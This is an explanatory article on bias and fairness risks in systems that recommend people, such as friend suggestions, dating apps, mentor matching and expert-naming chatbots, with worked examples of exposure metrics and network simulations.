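# Bias and fairness risks in recommender systems that match people to peers, mentors and role models

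## How systems that match people to people work

A people recommender is software that suggests people, or their accounts, to a user, much as an online shop suggests products. Social networks use people recommenders to suggest friends and accounts to follow, dating apps to choose whose profile a member sees next, and universities and professional bodies to find mentors for students. In *Effects of social recommendation*, a 2022 overview of the research, Horta Ribeiro describes their spread from social networks into expert finding, education, dating and employment.

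When a system suggests one person to another, either may gain a friend, a partner or a reference letter. Someone the system never suggests misses that chance, usually without finding out.

Systems that recommend people differ in whose agreement a connection requires. On Twitter (now X), one person can follow another without asking, so a suggestion succeeds as soon as the user follows the suggested person. A Facebook friendship, a date or a mentorship requires both people to agree. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Palomares, Porcel and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "reciprocal recommender" for a system whose suggestions succeed only if both sides accept. "Link recommendation" is a broader term for suggesting any new connection in a social network, whether or not the connection requires mutual consent.

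### Four cases

Facebook shows its users a row of profiles under the title "People You May Know". Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a public description that the company updated in December 2024, explains how the system chooses them. The system gathers profiles, such as those of friends of the user's friends or members of the same groups. It scores each profile by how likely the user is to engage with it, sorts the profiles by score, and filters out those that may break Facebook's rules. The ranking uses several predictions, including how likely the user is to send a friend request and how likely the other person is to accept it. To predict acceptance, Meta considers factors such as how many requests the suggested person has left pending and what share of earlier requests that person accepted. Instagram depends less on mutual agreement because most accounts are open to any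 follower. According to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, the candidates for Instagram's suggestions include popular accounts in the user's region, and the signals include how many people already follow an account.

On the dating app Hinge, members state preferences about the age, distance, ethnicity, religion and relationship type of the people they want to see. They can turn a preference into a "dealbreaker", and Hinge shows two members to each other only if each meets the other's dealbreakers. The app also uses data on whom a member has liked, matched with or skipped. Hinge's *Evolving Together* (2025) describes a new version of the recommender, which uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to predict whether interest will be mutual.

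Mentor matching can be much simpler. In 2020 the American Physician Scientists Association, a student-led body, paired students from underrepresented backgrounds with medical researchers for a summer of remote work. *The Virtual Summer Research Program* (Macedo, Christophers and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The program scored every possible pair, giving shared research interests a weight of six and skills that the mentor wanted a weight of two. It then picked the top three mentors for each student, with at most eight candidates per mentor. The mentors read the résumés and ranked the students, and the organisers made 156 matches, giving priority to students close to graduation. *A/B Testing of User Enrollment Forms to Enhance Diversity* (Syed, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes MyNRMN, a permanent American mentor-matching platform. It has a keyword search over members' CVs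 and publications, and a recommender that uses members' profiles and existing connections. A mentor who gets a request may accept it, decline it or leave it pending.

Chatbots are the newest systems that match people to people. A student can ask, "Who would be a good adviser for a thesis on coral reefs?" and get a few names, each with a sentence of praise. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) describes similar tools that take a research question in ordinary language and recommend scholarly papers, with justifications. A chatbot that recommends people has no membership list to draw on, so the professors it names never signed up and have no profile to correct or setting to change.

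### From many candidates to a short list

Most of these systems go through the same steps: they gather candidates, score them, rank them, show a few, and learn from the response.

The gathering step exists because large platforms have too many possible pairs of users to examine one by one. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the friend recommender of the Russial social network VK, whose graph holds 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. Those users form nearly 19 quadrillion possible pairs. VK therefore uses quick methods to collect plausible candidates for each user, and ranks only those candidates with models that need more computation. This matters for fairness because a person whom the quick methods miss cannot appear on the list, however well the ranking model would have scored them.

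After showing the list, the system records how the user responds. VK's log counts a suggestion as a success if the user added the friend and as a failure if the user hid the suggestion or did nothing, so a person whom the user merely overlooked goes into the data as a poor match. Twitter kept a similar log in the early 2010s, with the suggested account, its place in the list and the algorithm that produced it. *WTF*, a 2013 paper by Gupta, Goel and colleagues about Twitter's "Who to Follow" service, explains that engineers divided the number of new follows by the number of suggestions shown to get a "follow-through rate". Because users don't always engage with the accounts they follow, the engineers also measured how much a user later engaged with the account. Both measures describe the user who received the suggestion and don't record how often the service passed over a given account.

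A chatbot combines these steps. Its candidates come from its training text or a web search, and its ranking is the order in which it lists them. It usually cannot track whether the student wrote to the professor or whether the professor replied.

### Scoring methods

The oldest score is a count of mutual friends. If six of the people Ana follows also follow Ben, Ben scores six. A common refinement, the Adamic–Adar score, gives less weight to a shared friend who has many friends, since two people knowing the same celebrity is weak evidence of a connection between them. The social network VK still uses Adamic–Adar to gather candidates.

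Random walks extend the idea beyond friends of friends. Personalised PageRank, an adaptation of the method Google devised for ranking web pages, imagines a walker who starts at the user's own account and keeps following links at random. Before each step there is a fixed chance that the walker goes back to the start instead. The score of an account is the share of visits it receives. In symbols, as Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, set it out, the scores π for a user satisfy

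π = (1 − α)e + απW

where α is the probability of following a link, e puts all its weight on the user, and W holds the probabilities of moving from each account to the next. At the usual value, α = 0.85, the walker follows between five and six links on average before returning. An account can score well because it lies close to the user or because a great many paths lead to it, and the second route favours accounts with many followers.

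Twitter built "Who to Follow" on such a walk. The service put roughly the 500 highest-scoring accounts, which its engineers called the user's "circle of trust", on one side of a new, smaller network, and everyone those accounts followed on the other. A second algorithm, SALSA, then walked back and forth between the two sides, from a trusted account to someone it follows, and from there to another trusted account that follows the same person. High-scoring accounts on the second side became suggestions to follow. High scorers within the circle counted as similar to the user, and Twitter could suggest those too. In practice, the standard version of the service combined the output of about 20 algorithms.

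Collaborative filtering compares members' behaviour rather than their friendship links. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, treat two members as similar in taste if they send messages to the same people, and as similar in attractiveness if they receive messages from the same people. If Tom and Sam have written to several of the same women, the site can show Tom the other women Sam has written to. The method needs no profile information, but its recommendations can still reflect age, looks or ethnicity if members choose whom to message on those grounds, because it uses their choices as data.

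An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user's position in the network, computed so that users with similar surroundings get similar lists. The system can then score two people by how similar their lists are. VK's model combines a user's identity, sex, age and number of friends with information from the surrounding network. It produces two lists for each user, one for receiving suggestions and one for being suggested to others. Embeddings are hard to inspect because the whole list may reveal a user's sex and home town even if no single number represents either.

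A reciprocal recommender has to combine two predictions, how much x would like y and how much y would like x. Palomares and colleagues describe the harmonic mean as the most common way to do it:

mutual score = 2 / (1/p(x,y) + 1/p(y,x))

Suppose a system predicts x's interest in y at 0.9 and y's interest in x at 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5, the same as for a pair who both score 0.5. The harmonic mean is 0.18 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so ranking by it moves a pair down the list when either person is likely to refuse. This spares people rejection. But if the system predicts y's answer from how similar people behaved, it can also hide y from x when y would have said yes.

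Expert finders score people using documents. *Learning to Rank Academic Experts in the DBLP Dataset* (2015) describes two standard approaches. The system either merges everything about a candidate into one long profile and compares that with the query, or finds documents on the topic and then credits the people associated with them. Both approaches give a low score to a person who knows a subject well but has written little about it.

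A language model without web search has no such index. It generates names from statistical patterns in its training text, and Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, point out that this recall determines what the model offers before it uses any search tool. If the model has learned too little about a person, it may answer "unknown" or make up a biography. This process doesn't check whether a professor is still alive or taking students.

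### What sets people apart from products

A streaming service can recommend one film to a million viewers on the same evening, but a mentor with room for two students gains nothing from a thousand requests, and neither do most of the students who send them. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) addresses this by capping how often the system may recommend each person. The platform then has to ration access to the people most in demand by deciding which users see them. The summer program did this by hand, with a limit of eight candidates per mentor.

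People can also refuse a match. Palomares and colleagues count a reciprocal suggestion as a failure if the user ignores it, or if the user acts on it and the other person declines or reads the message and never answers. A successful match may make both people unavailable for other matches, which seldom happens when a system recommends items such as books.

Being recommended to others can also harm people. A Facebook user who accepts friend requests only from friends of friends also becomes visible in "People You May Know" only to friends of friends, which helps protect someone who is avoiding a former partner. But privacy can have drawbacks. A Hinge member who answers "prefer not to say" to a question about a subject such as drinking or family plans disappears from the feeds of everyone who has a dealbreaker on that subject. Suggested people can also harm users. Palomares and colleagues mention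 scammers on dating sites, who are a particular problem for recommenders because their profiles are likely to become popular.

### Homophily, popularity bias and the feedback loop

Three concepts recur in research on how these systems go wrong.

Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others who resemble them. For example, graduates of one university follow one another, so a system that counts mutual friends suggests more graduates of that university to each of them. Twitter's engineers explicitly relied on homophily to explain why similar users make good suggestions.

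Popularity bias means recommending already popular people more often than their fit to the user would justify. A dating app has this bias if it shows one much-liked profile first to every member, including those who share nothing with its owner. A system can use popularity as a signal without being biased. According to Fortune (2024), Hinge's separate "Standouts" feed showcases profiles that get the most attention and that the app expects the member to like. Whether such a feed is biased depends on how much more weight it gives to attention than to fit.

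A system creates a feedback loop when it uses accepted recommendations as data for the next ones. Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025) write in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, "What the system shows today constrains the data available tomorrow." A new mentor who never appears on a list gets no requests, which then looks like a lack of demand.

### Three separate risks

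The first risk is unequal treatment of groups, where a recommender gives members of one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, less exposure or worse suggestions than comparable members of another. Exposure is the attention a person can expect from being recommended, which depends on how often they are recommended and how high in the list they appear. The second risk is concentration of attention, where a few people receive most of the exposure, regardless of their group. The third is dangerous or unwanted contact, where the system introduces a user to someone who defrauds, harasses or assaults them, or shows a person to someone they are hiding from.

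Unequal treatment of groups, concentrated exposure and dangerous contact can each occur without the others. A mentoring site might show every male mentor to ten students a month and every female mentor to five. Its exposure wouldn't be concentrated on a few mentors, but it would treat women worse. A dating app might split nearly all its exposure equally between the most popular one percent of men and the most popular one percent of women. Men and women would then get equal exposure overall, but almost all members would rarely be shown to anyone. An app that showed all its members equally often would show a man whom several women had reported for assault as often as anyone else.

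## How unfairness in matching is measured

Researchers have formulas for measuring two of these risks, unequal treatment of groups and concentration of attention. The formulas often give conflicting results for the same list of recommendations.

A mentoring site shows 1,000 students the same ten mentor profiles in the same order. The first seven mentors belong to a majority group and the last three to a minority. The relevance score is the site's estimate of the chance that a student who looks at a profile will want to contact the mentor. The exposure weight stands for the chance that a student looks that far down the list.

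| Rank | Group | Relevance score | Exposure weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Majority | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Majority | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Majority | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Majority | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Majority | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 7 | Majority | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | Minority | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 9 | Minority | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 10 | Minority | 0.43 | 0.29 |

### A group's share of exposure

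The weights follow the formula 1/log2(1 + rank), a common choice in research on search engines. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define a person's exposure as

exposure(i) = Σ P(i,j) · v(j), summed over all ranks j

where v(j) is the weight of rank j and P(i,j) is the probability that the system puts person i at that rank. The formula needs a probability because a system may shuffle its list from one user to the next. On the mentoring site the order never changes, so a mentor's exposure is just the weight of his or her rank. The minority's three weights add up to 0.91, out of a total of 4.54. The minority therefore gets 20% of the exposure, though it makes up 30% of the list. The average minority mentor gets 0.30 and the average majority mentor 0.52, a ratio of 0.58. Equal group exposure, which computer scientists call demographic parity, would require a ratio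 of 1.

The result depends on the weight given to each rank. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2025) mentions 1/rank as another common choice, which would lower the minority's share to 11%. A platform can run an experiment to measure how far down the list its own users look, rather than guess.

In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) measure unfairness without weights. They subtract the minority's share of the population from its share of the top 10% of a ranking, the top 20% and so on, then average the differences. The mentoring list has no minority mentor in the first seven places, so its average difference is −0.24. They count averages between −0.05 and 0.05 as fair, a margin they describe as arbitrary.

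A single short list is weak evidence on either measure. If the mentors at ranks 1 and 8 swapped places, the minority's share of exposure would rise from 20% to 35%. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that scores for small groups are too noisy to compare with a fixed threshold. Auditors should instead test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

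### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Equal exposure takes no account of how well people fit what the user wants. Singh and Joachims therefore propose a second measure, which divides each group's average exposure by its average relevance and compares the results:

ratio = [exposure(minority) / relevance(minority)] / [exposure(majority) / relevance(majority)]

On the mentoring site, average relevance is 0.46 for the minority and 0.80 for the majority. Both groups get 0.65 units of exposure per unit of relevance, so the ratio is 1.00. The list therefore passes this test, although it falls far short of equal exposure.

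The relevance ratio is useful where sorting by score turns a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. In an example from Singh and Joachims, six job applicants have scores from 0.81 down to 0.76, with the three men just ahead of the three women. The groups' average scores differ by only 0.03, but the sorted list gives the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance.

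Group averages can also hide unfairness between individuals. *Equity of Attention* (2018) asks that each person receive attention in proportion to his or her own relevance. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) states the corresponding measure, after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1:

individual unfairness = Σ | total exposure(i) − total relevance(i) |, summed over all people i

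The first mentor on the list has 14% of the relevance but gets 22% of the exposure. The mentors at ranks 4 to 7 each get about a fifth less exposure than their relevance would justify. All five are in the majority group, so the group average doesn't show the gap between them.

No order of the ten profiles would fix this. Between ranks 1 and 2, relevance falls by 5% and exposure by 37%. *What's in a Query* (2025) explains that attention usually declines down a list at a different rate from relevance, which makes it hard to match the two within one ranking. That paper and *Equity of Attention* therefore add up exposure and relevance over many lists, so that a high rank in a later list can make up for a low rank in an earlier one.

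Exposure cannot always be exactly proportional to a candidate's score. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) considers a search in which one candidate fits perfectly and the rest hardly at all. Whoever ranks second gets more exposure than their low score warrants, so a strict ratio of exposure to score shows unfairness even when the best candidate is ranked first.

### Requests, acceptances and matches

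Mentors presumably care more about requests from students than about exposure. Singh and Joachims model the chance of a click as the chance that a user looks at a profile, multiplied by the profile's relevance. If requests are treated as clicks, the 1,000 students send about 435 requests to the average majority mentor and 140 to the average minority mentor. A mentor with a low relevance score gets fewer requests both because fewer students look that far down the list and because those who do look are less likely to send one. The relevance ratio is 0.56 when it is calculated with requests instead of exposure, so a list that shares out exposure in proportion to relevance doesn't share out requests in proportion to relevance.

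Another measure for reciprocal recommenders is the acceptance rate, the share of requests that the recommended person accepts. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) describes a broader version used at the professional network, which counts a connection as "good" if the recommended member accepts the invitation, replies to a message and doesn't report the person who made contact. LinkedIn checked whether connections to women were good at similar rates under an old and a new version of its recommender. Because the definition includes reports, this check can detect some unwanted contact, which measures of exposure cannot.

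Two groups of mentors can have equal acceptance rates but gain very different numbers of students. If every mentor accepted half of the requests they received, the average majority mentor would gain 217 students and the average minority mentor 70. If each mentor had room for only two students and filled both places, mentors in both groups would have the same number of matches, but the acceptance rate would be about 0.5% for the majority and 1.4% for the minority. The majority mentors would also have three times as many applicants to choose from, which a count of matches would not show.

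### Concentration of attention

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequally a system spreads exposure over individuals. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives it as

Gini = Σ (2j − n − 1) · x(j) / (n · Σ x(j))

where n is the number of people and x(j) is the j-th smallest exposure. It is 0 if everyone gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if one person gets it all.

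The mentoring list has a Gini coefficient of 0.22. Espín-Noboa and colleagues, who apply the coefficient to ranking scores, call anything under 0.3 very low. But the coefficient does not measure how exposure is divided between groups, and it is the same for any order of the ten profiles. Moving the three minority mentors to the top would raise their share of exposure from 20% to 47% without changing the coefficient.

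The coefficient also depends on who is counted. If the site had 1,000 mentors and only these ten ever appeared, it would be 0.99. Interpreting the coefficient also requires a baseline. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found a coefficient of 0.83 for how often the accounts that participants followed appeared in their timelines. The number of posts from each of those accounts was already very unequal, with a coefficient of 0.72, so Twitter's recommender accounted for only part of the inequality.

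Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe LinkedIn's use of a different measure, the Atkinson index:

A = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ x(i)^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean(x), for ε ≠ 1

The parameter ε represents how much the person using the index dislikes inequality. For the mentoring list, the index is 0.04 at ε = 0.5, which means that someone with this degree of dislike would give up 4% of all exposure to have the rest spread equally. At ε = 2 the index is 0.13, so someone with this stronger dislike would give up 13%.

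LinkedIn's researchers find ε by asking people to imagine running a company that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from half of its users. They then ask for the smallest number of weekly visits each person would accept if that half's share fell to 70%. An answer of about 750,000 implies ε = 0.5.

The Atkinson index, like the Gini coefficient, requires no data on sex or ethnicity. Saint-Jacques and colleagues see this as a strength, because the index can reveal a widening gap that nobody thought to monitor, such as one between people with many professional contacts and people with few. But two managers who choose different values of ε can disagree about the same change to a product. When ε is 1 or more, the index equals 1 if even one person has no exposure, regardless of how exposure is distributed among everyone else. Those values are therefore unusable on a large platform, where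 many people may never appear in a list.

### Parity and diversity

Studies of chatbots that name experts often look only at who is on the list. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, use two such measures. Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the list, a measure of how evenly it divides among categories, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Parity is the closeness of the list's make-up to that of a reference population:

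diversity = −Σ p(f) · log p(f) / log(number of categories)

parity = 1 − ½ Σ | p(f) − q(f) |

where p(f) is the share of the list in category f and q(f) is that category's share of the reference population.

The mentoring list has a diversity of 0.88. If 30% of all the site's mentors belong to the minority, the list has a perfect parity of 1, even though minority mentors are in the bottom three places. Calculating parity from shares of exposure instead of shares of the list would lower it to 0.90.

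Parity and diversity can also move in opposite directions. Replacing two of the majority mentors with minority mentors would split the list evenly, raising diversity to 1 but lowering parity to 0.80. In a field where 10% of the experts are women, a list with no women has a parity of 0.90, higher than the 0.60 of an evenly split list. Parity alone is therefore a poor guide when the group is small. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked language models for gender-balanced lists of physicists, gender diversity rose while gender parity hardly changed.

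A list can also score well on gender and ethnicity while naming only famous people. In a sequel also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) therefore add a measure of popularity bias. It is the share of recommended scholars in the top third of their reference population by publications or citations.

### Envy-freeness

Tomita and Yokoyama take a test from the economics of fair division, the study of how to share out goods. They start from the number of matches a person can expect:

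expected matches(i) = Σ p(i,j) · p(j,i) · e(i,j) · e(j,i), summed over everyone j on the other side

Here p(i,j) is the predicted chance that i would choose j, and e(i,j) is the chance that i notices j in i's list. A member envies another on the same side if the first would expect more matches by taking the second's positions in people's lists. A system is doubly envy-free if nobody on either side envies anyone.

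At rank 1, the last mentor on the list would get 3.5 times as much exposure and could expect 3.5 times as many matches. Every mentor below rank 1 envies the first. Shuffling the list at random for each student would end the envy, but it could waste places. Tomita and Yokoyama imagine two people competing for the top place in a third person's list, when only one of them wants a match. A random order gives the top place half the time to the person who doesn't want a match, which halves the other's expected matches.

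The test requires no group labels and no view about how much exposure anyone deserves. It also still works under some kinds of prejudice. If every student is equally reluctant to choose a certain mentor, the mentor's expected matches shrink by the same factor at every rank, so the mentor would still benefit from a higher place. But if a dating app predicts that majority members will always reject minority members, minority members would gain nothing from places in majority members' lists, and the app could keep the two groups entirely apart without creating envy.

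### The dispute over the baseline

Except for envy-freeness, every measure of how a system treats a group needs a baseline, which is the share the group ought to have. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) examines the possible baselines for Breeze, a dating app whose operator suspected that its algorithm showed dark-skinned members less often than light-skinned ones.

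The simplest baseline is the group's share of users, which is 30% on the mentoring site. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find that this baseline seems to suit romantic matching, where members of every ethnicity have an equal right to be seen. It is also easy to explain and check.

The main objection to equal exposure is that it ignores relevance. Singh and Joachims cut the scores of the three women in their job example to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule still produces the same ranking, and roughly every second place goes to someone almost no employer wants. Groups may also receive different exposure for harmless reasons. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a dating app where members of one minority tend to find a partner on the first date and leave, while members of another date for longer. The app shows the first group less, and it isn't clear that this harms anyone.

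One way to measure unfairness is to compare only people who are equally active. But people whom an app rarely shows may lose interest and become inactive, in which case this adjustment hides the harm. Equal overall results can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara points out that a model can favour members of a group on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the two biases cancel out.

If exposure should instead follow relevance, the minority on the mentoring site should get 20%, which is what it does get. This baseline accounts for what users are looking for. A student of coral reefs has little use for a specialist in medieval law, whatever group the specialist belongs to. The baseline is harder to defend in dating because, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, it implies that some ethnic groups have more merit than others.

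The objection that applies everywhere is that systems learn relevance from people's choices, and those choices may be prejudiced. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, express the problem as

observed appeal = β · true relevance

where β is 1 for a group that users judge fairly and lower for a group they underrate. Suppose that β is 0.58 for the minority mentors. Their true scores are then 0.86, 0.79 and 0.74, and their average is 0.80, the same as the majority's. Sorted by true scores, they would stand at ranks 3, 6 and 8. The list passed the relevance test only because prejudice had lowered the scores it relied on.

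When Vardasbi and colleagues varied β in a Yahoo search dataset, stronger bias hurt the underrated group's ranking, helped the other group's and made the overall ranking less accurate, which harms users too. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that a 3% gap between men and women might simply reflect 3% of employers being biased, but they set the problem aside.

The last baseline is the scores people would have had without prejudice. It seems the fairest, since it keeps real differences in fit and removes only the bias, but it depends on β, which nobody can observe. With β at 0.58, the minority mentors are due 30% of exposure, while with β at 0.8, the same clicks would imply 24%.

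To estimate β, Vardasbi and colleagues assume that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups. If they applied this assumption to each search separately, it would always give the groups equal exposure, which is the first baseline. They therefore apply it to a pool of many searches, so one group can still be more relevant in a particular search. The result still depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius make a similar criticism of causal models, which try to separate acceptable from unacceptable reasons for a gap. Several models can fit the same situation, and the verdict depends on which one is used.

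Vardasbi and colleagues limit their method to cases with a common standard of relevance, such as selecting job applicants, and exclude personal choices such as finding a roommate. Mentoring is closer to selecting job applicants, because a site can score a mentor's research field, skills and free places without using students' past clicks. A relevance baseline built on these facts avoids much of the objection about prejudice. In dating, which is more like finding a roommate, the only evidence of relevance is whom people choose. A dating app should therefore probably start from the share of users, and the company should explain any large gap.

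## What network models and simulations show

A group's share of exposure describes a recommender's output at one moment. It can't show whether the recommender caused a gap between groups, because some people were already popular before the system recommended anyone. Platforms usually keep their algorithms and data private, so researchers often build an artificial network, run a recommender on it for many rounds, and record who gains followers.

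### How to build a network

The model of Espín-Noboa and colleagues has the usual ingredients. The program creates 2,000 users and labels between 10% and 50% of them as the minority. It then adds follows one at a time, with a few very active users doing much of the following. When user i follows someone, the chance that it is user j is

P(i follows j) = h(i,j) · k(j) / Σ h(i,l) · k(l), summed over all users l

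where k(j) is the number of followers j already has and h(i,j) is the preference of i's group for j's group. A preference of 0.5 is neutral. If a group's preference for its own members is 0.8, its preference for the other group is 0.2. A majority member is then as likely to follow a minority user with 40 followers as a majority user with 10. A group with a preference below 0.5 for its own members is heterophilic, meaning that it leans towards the other group. The program stops at about 6,000 follows, or three per user.

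The k(j) part of the formula represents preferential attachment, the tendency of people who already have followers to attract more. It produces a few highly connected users, or hubs. When Espín-Noboa and colleagues switched homophily off and kept preferential attachment, PageRank scores had a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, but the minority got its fair share of top ranks. With both on, the coefficient rose to between 0.7 and 0.9, and one group was often over-represented at the top.

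A homophilic majority usually pushed the minority down the ranking. Lengthening the list didn't help, since a minority under-represented in the top 5% could still be under-represented in the top 80%.

These simulated networks are only partly realistic. Espín-Noboa and colleagues fitted their model to four real networks. Preferential attachment alone best explained the rankings in a physics citation network and a retweet network. For links between political blogs and between Wikipedia pages about American politicians, the best explanation combined preferential attachment with homophily.

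Researchers simulate the feedback loop by running a recommender on the finished network, adding the suggested connections that users accept, and running the recommender again on the altered network.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 users, 200 belong to a minority group and everyone follows 20 people. Majority members follow their own group 90% of the time, and minority members follow theirs 60%. With no preference, the figures would be 80% and 20%, so both groups favor their own members (homophily), the minority more strongly.

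Ana belongs to the majority. A simple recommender picks someone she follows at random, then picks someone whom that person follows. This two-step walk can reach the minority by two routes:

through a majority member: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

through a minority member: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

For Ana, a majority member, the walk reaches the minority 15% of the time, although only 10% of the people she follows belong to it. For a minority member, the walk reaches the minority 40% of the time, compared with 60% of current follows. Across all users, the minority gets 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 20% of suggestions, which equals its share of the population.

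Most recommenders, however, count the paths to each candidate and show the people with the highest counts, rather than drawing suggestions at random. Suppose 1% of each group are hubs, and together they receive a tenth of the follows that go to their group. There are then eight majority hubs and two minority hubs, each with 200 followers.

On average, 4.25 of the people Ana follows also follow any given majority hub, 3.0 follow any given minority hub, and fewer than 0.4 follow any other given person. If each hub's count equals its average and the site shows Ana the three people with the highest counts whom she doesn't yet follow, all three are majority hubs. The minority's share of her list falls from 15% to zero. The minority hubs have as many followers as the majority hubs, 200 each, but 120 of those followers belong to the minority, and Ana follows few minority members.

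Minority members see the two minority hubs at the top, but most already follow at least one of them. The minority's share of all suggestions drops from 20% to about 5%, and only ten of the 1,000 people are ever suggested.

A small change reverses the result for Ana. If majority members had no preference and followed their own group 80% of the time, a minority hub would score 5.6 on average and a majority hub 3.6, so minority hubs would lead her list. Showing only the top scores always favours hubs, but which group's hubs it favours depends on how strongly each group prefers its own.

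### The algorithmic glass ceiling

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau published the best-known mathematical model of this problem in 2018, and The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains it. Newcomers join the network one at a time, and each belongs to the minority with probability r. A newcomer either picks an existing user at random or copies one of a random user's links, which favours popular people. Newcomers always accept someone from their own group, but accept someone from the other group only with probability ρ and otherwise try again. In the version with a recommender, some links come from a two-step random walk instead.

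The minority loses links even when both groups are equally reluctant to follow each other. Suppose that r is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and newcomers pick at random. Majority newcomers then follow a minority member 11% of the time, and minority newcomers 33% of the time. Since four in five newcomers belong to the majority, the minority gets about 16% of new links rather than 20%. Copying links then increases that deficit. Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau proved that the minority's share of links settles below its share of the population, and lower still with the recommender.

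According to *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018), the researchers also tested two recommenders on likes and comments among 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women, from before Instagram began suggesting accounts. Men were 1.2 times as likely to react to a man's photo as to a woman's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to react to a woman's photo as to a man's. Women made up 48% of users with at least ten connections, but 36% of those the Adamic–Adar score would suggest to at least ten people and 30% of those the random walk would. According to The Morning Paper, the drop was steeper among the most recommended users, which is why the researchers call it a glass ceiling.

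Women were the larger group in this data, so the theorem about a numerical minority doesn't explain the result. The Morning Paper attributes it to a difference in homophily, with men favouring men slightly more than women favoured women. A reader of the blog objected that men might have posted better photos. That could explain part of the original gap, and even some of the widening, because a score that rewards popularity also magnifies small differences in quality. The Instagram test was also run on existing data, and no users saw the suggestions, so it shows whom the algorithms would have favoured in a single round but not how users would have responded.

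### Twenty rounds on a Spanish network

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) set out to track the effects of recommendations over time. A 2020 study by some of the same researchers, which covered a single round of recommendations, found that homophily helped drive shifts in visibility between groups. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) list the 2020 study among several in which exposure tilted towards the more homophilic group, even when that group was the minority.

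For the longer simulation, Fabbri and colleagues started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, once known as "the Spanish Facebook", and the 2.8 million links between them. They split the users into two groups at age 16, which gave a minority of 30%. They made four more networks by relabelling users and redirecting links. They measured homophily as the share of a group's links that stay inside the group, minus the group's share of users. By this measure, the majority in the worked example scores 0.1 and the minority 0.4.

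In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of users received three suggestions each and accepted one on average. The recommenders were Adamic–Adar, SALSA (the algorithm behind Twitter's "Who to Follow"), a form of collaborative filtering, and a random choice among friends of friends.

A homophilic minority received more than its share of suggestions from all four recommenders. This held for minorities of 10%, 30% and 45%. It also held when both groups were homophilic, with homophily scores of 0.6 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority. A heterophilic minority received less than its share. SALSA and collaborative filtering had the largest effects. Under collaborative filtering, the homophilic minority's advantage grew quickly and then levelled off, while under SALSA it was still growing after 20 rounds.

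The gain went to very few people. In the network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the 1% of users with the most followers received more than 75% of their group's exposure after five rounds. In the network with a heterophilic minority, after 15 rounds the recommender suggested only the top 3% of the majority. Adamic–Adar concentrated exposure less, but about a fifth of users still received 75% of it. The Gini coefficient for followers rose in both groups in every network. A homophilic minority can therefore receive more exposure than its share of the population while nearly all its members receive little.

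### Five recommenders compared

Ferrara and colleagues compared five algorithms on networks of 1,000 users with a 30% minority, varying the homophily of both groups in steps of 0.1. They built four networks for each combination of homophily values. In every round, each user followed the top suggestion and dropped one existing link at random. After 30 rounds, users had received as many new links as the average user had at the start. The researchers defined visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of users by PageRank.

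| Algorithm | Whom it suggests | Where the minority mainly lost visibility | Inequality of followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | The account a restarting random walk visits most | Both groups heterophilic, or both equally and strongly homophilic | Rose |
| Who-to-Follow | Accounts followed by the user's "circle of trust" | Same as personalised PageRank | Rose |
| Two-hops | The account with the most two-step paths from the user | Same as personalised PageRank | Rose |
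| Common-followed | The user who follows the most similar set of accounts | Minority more homophilic than the majority, or both groups heterophilic | Rose |
| Node2Vec | The user with the most similar embedding | Both groups heterophilic, with gains elsewhere of similar size | Fell |

All the algorithms except Node2Vec lowered the minority's visibility more often than the majority's, but the typical change was close to zero with personalised PageRank, Who-to-Follow and two-hops. Many of the losses occurred in networks where the minority began with more than its share of top ranks because a heterophilic majority had been following it. In those networks, losing visibility could bring the minority closer to parity.

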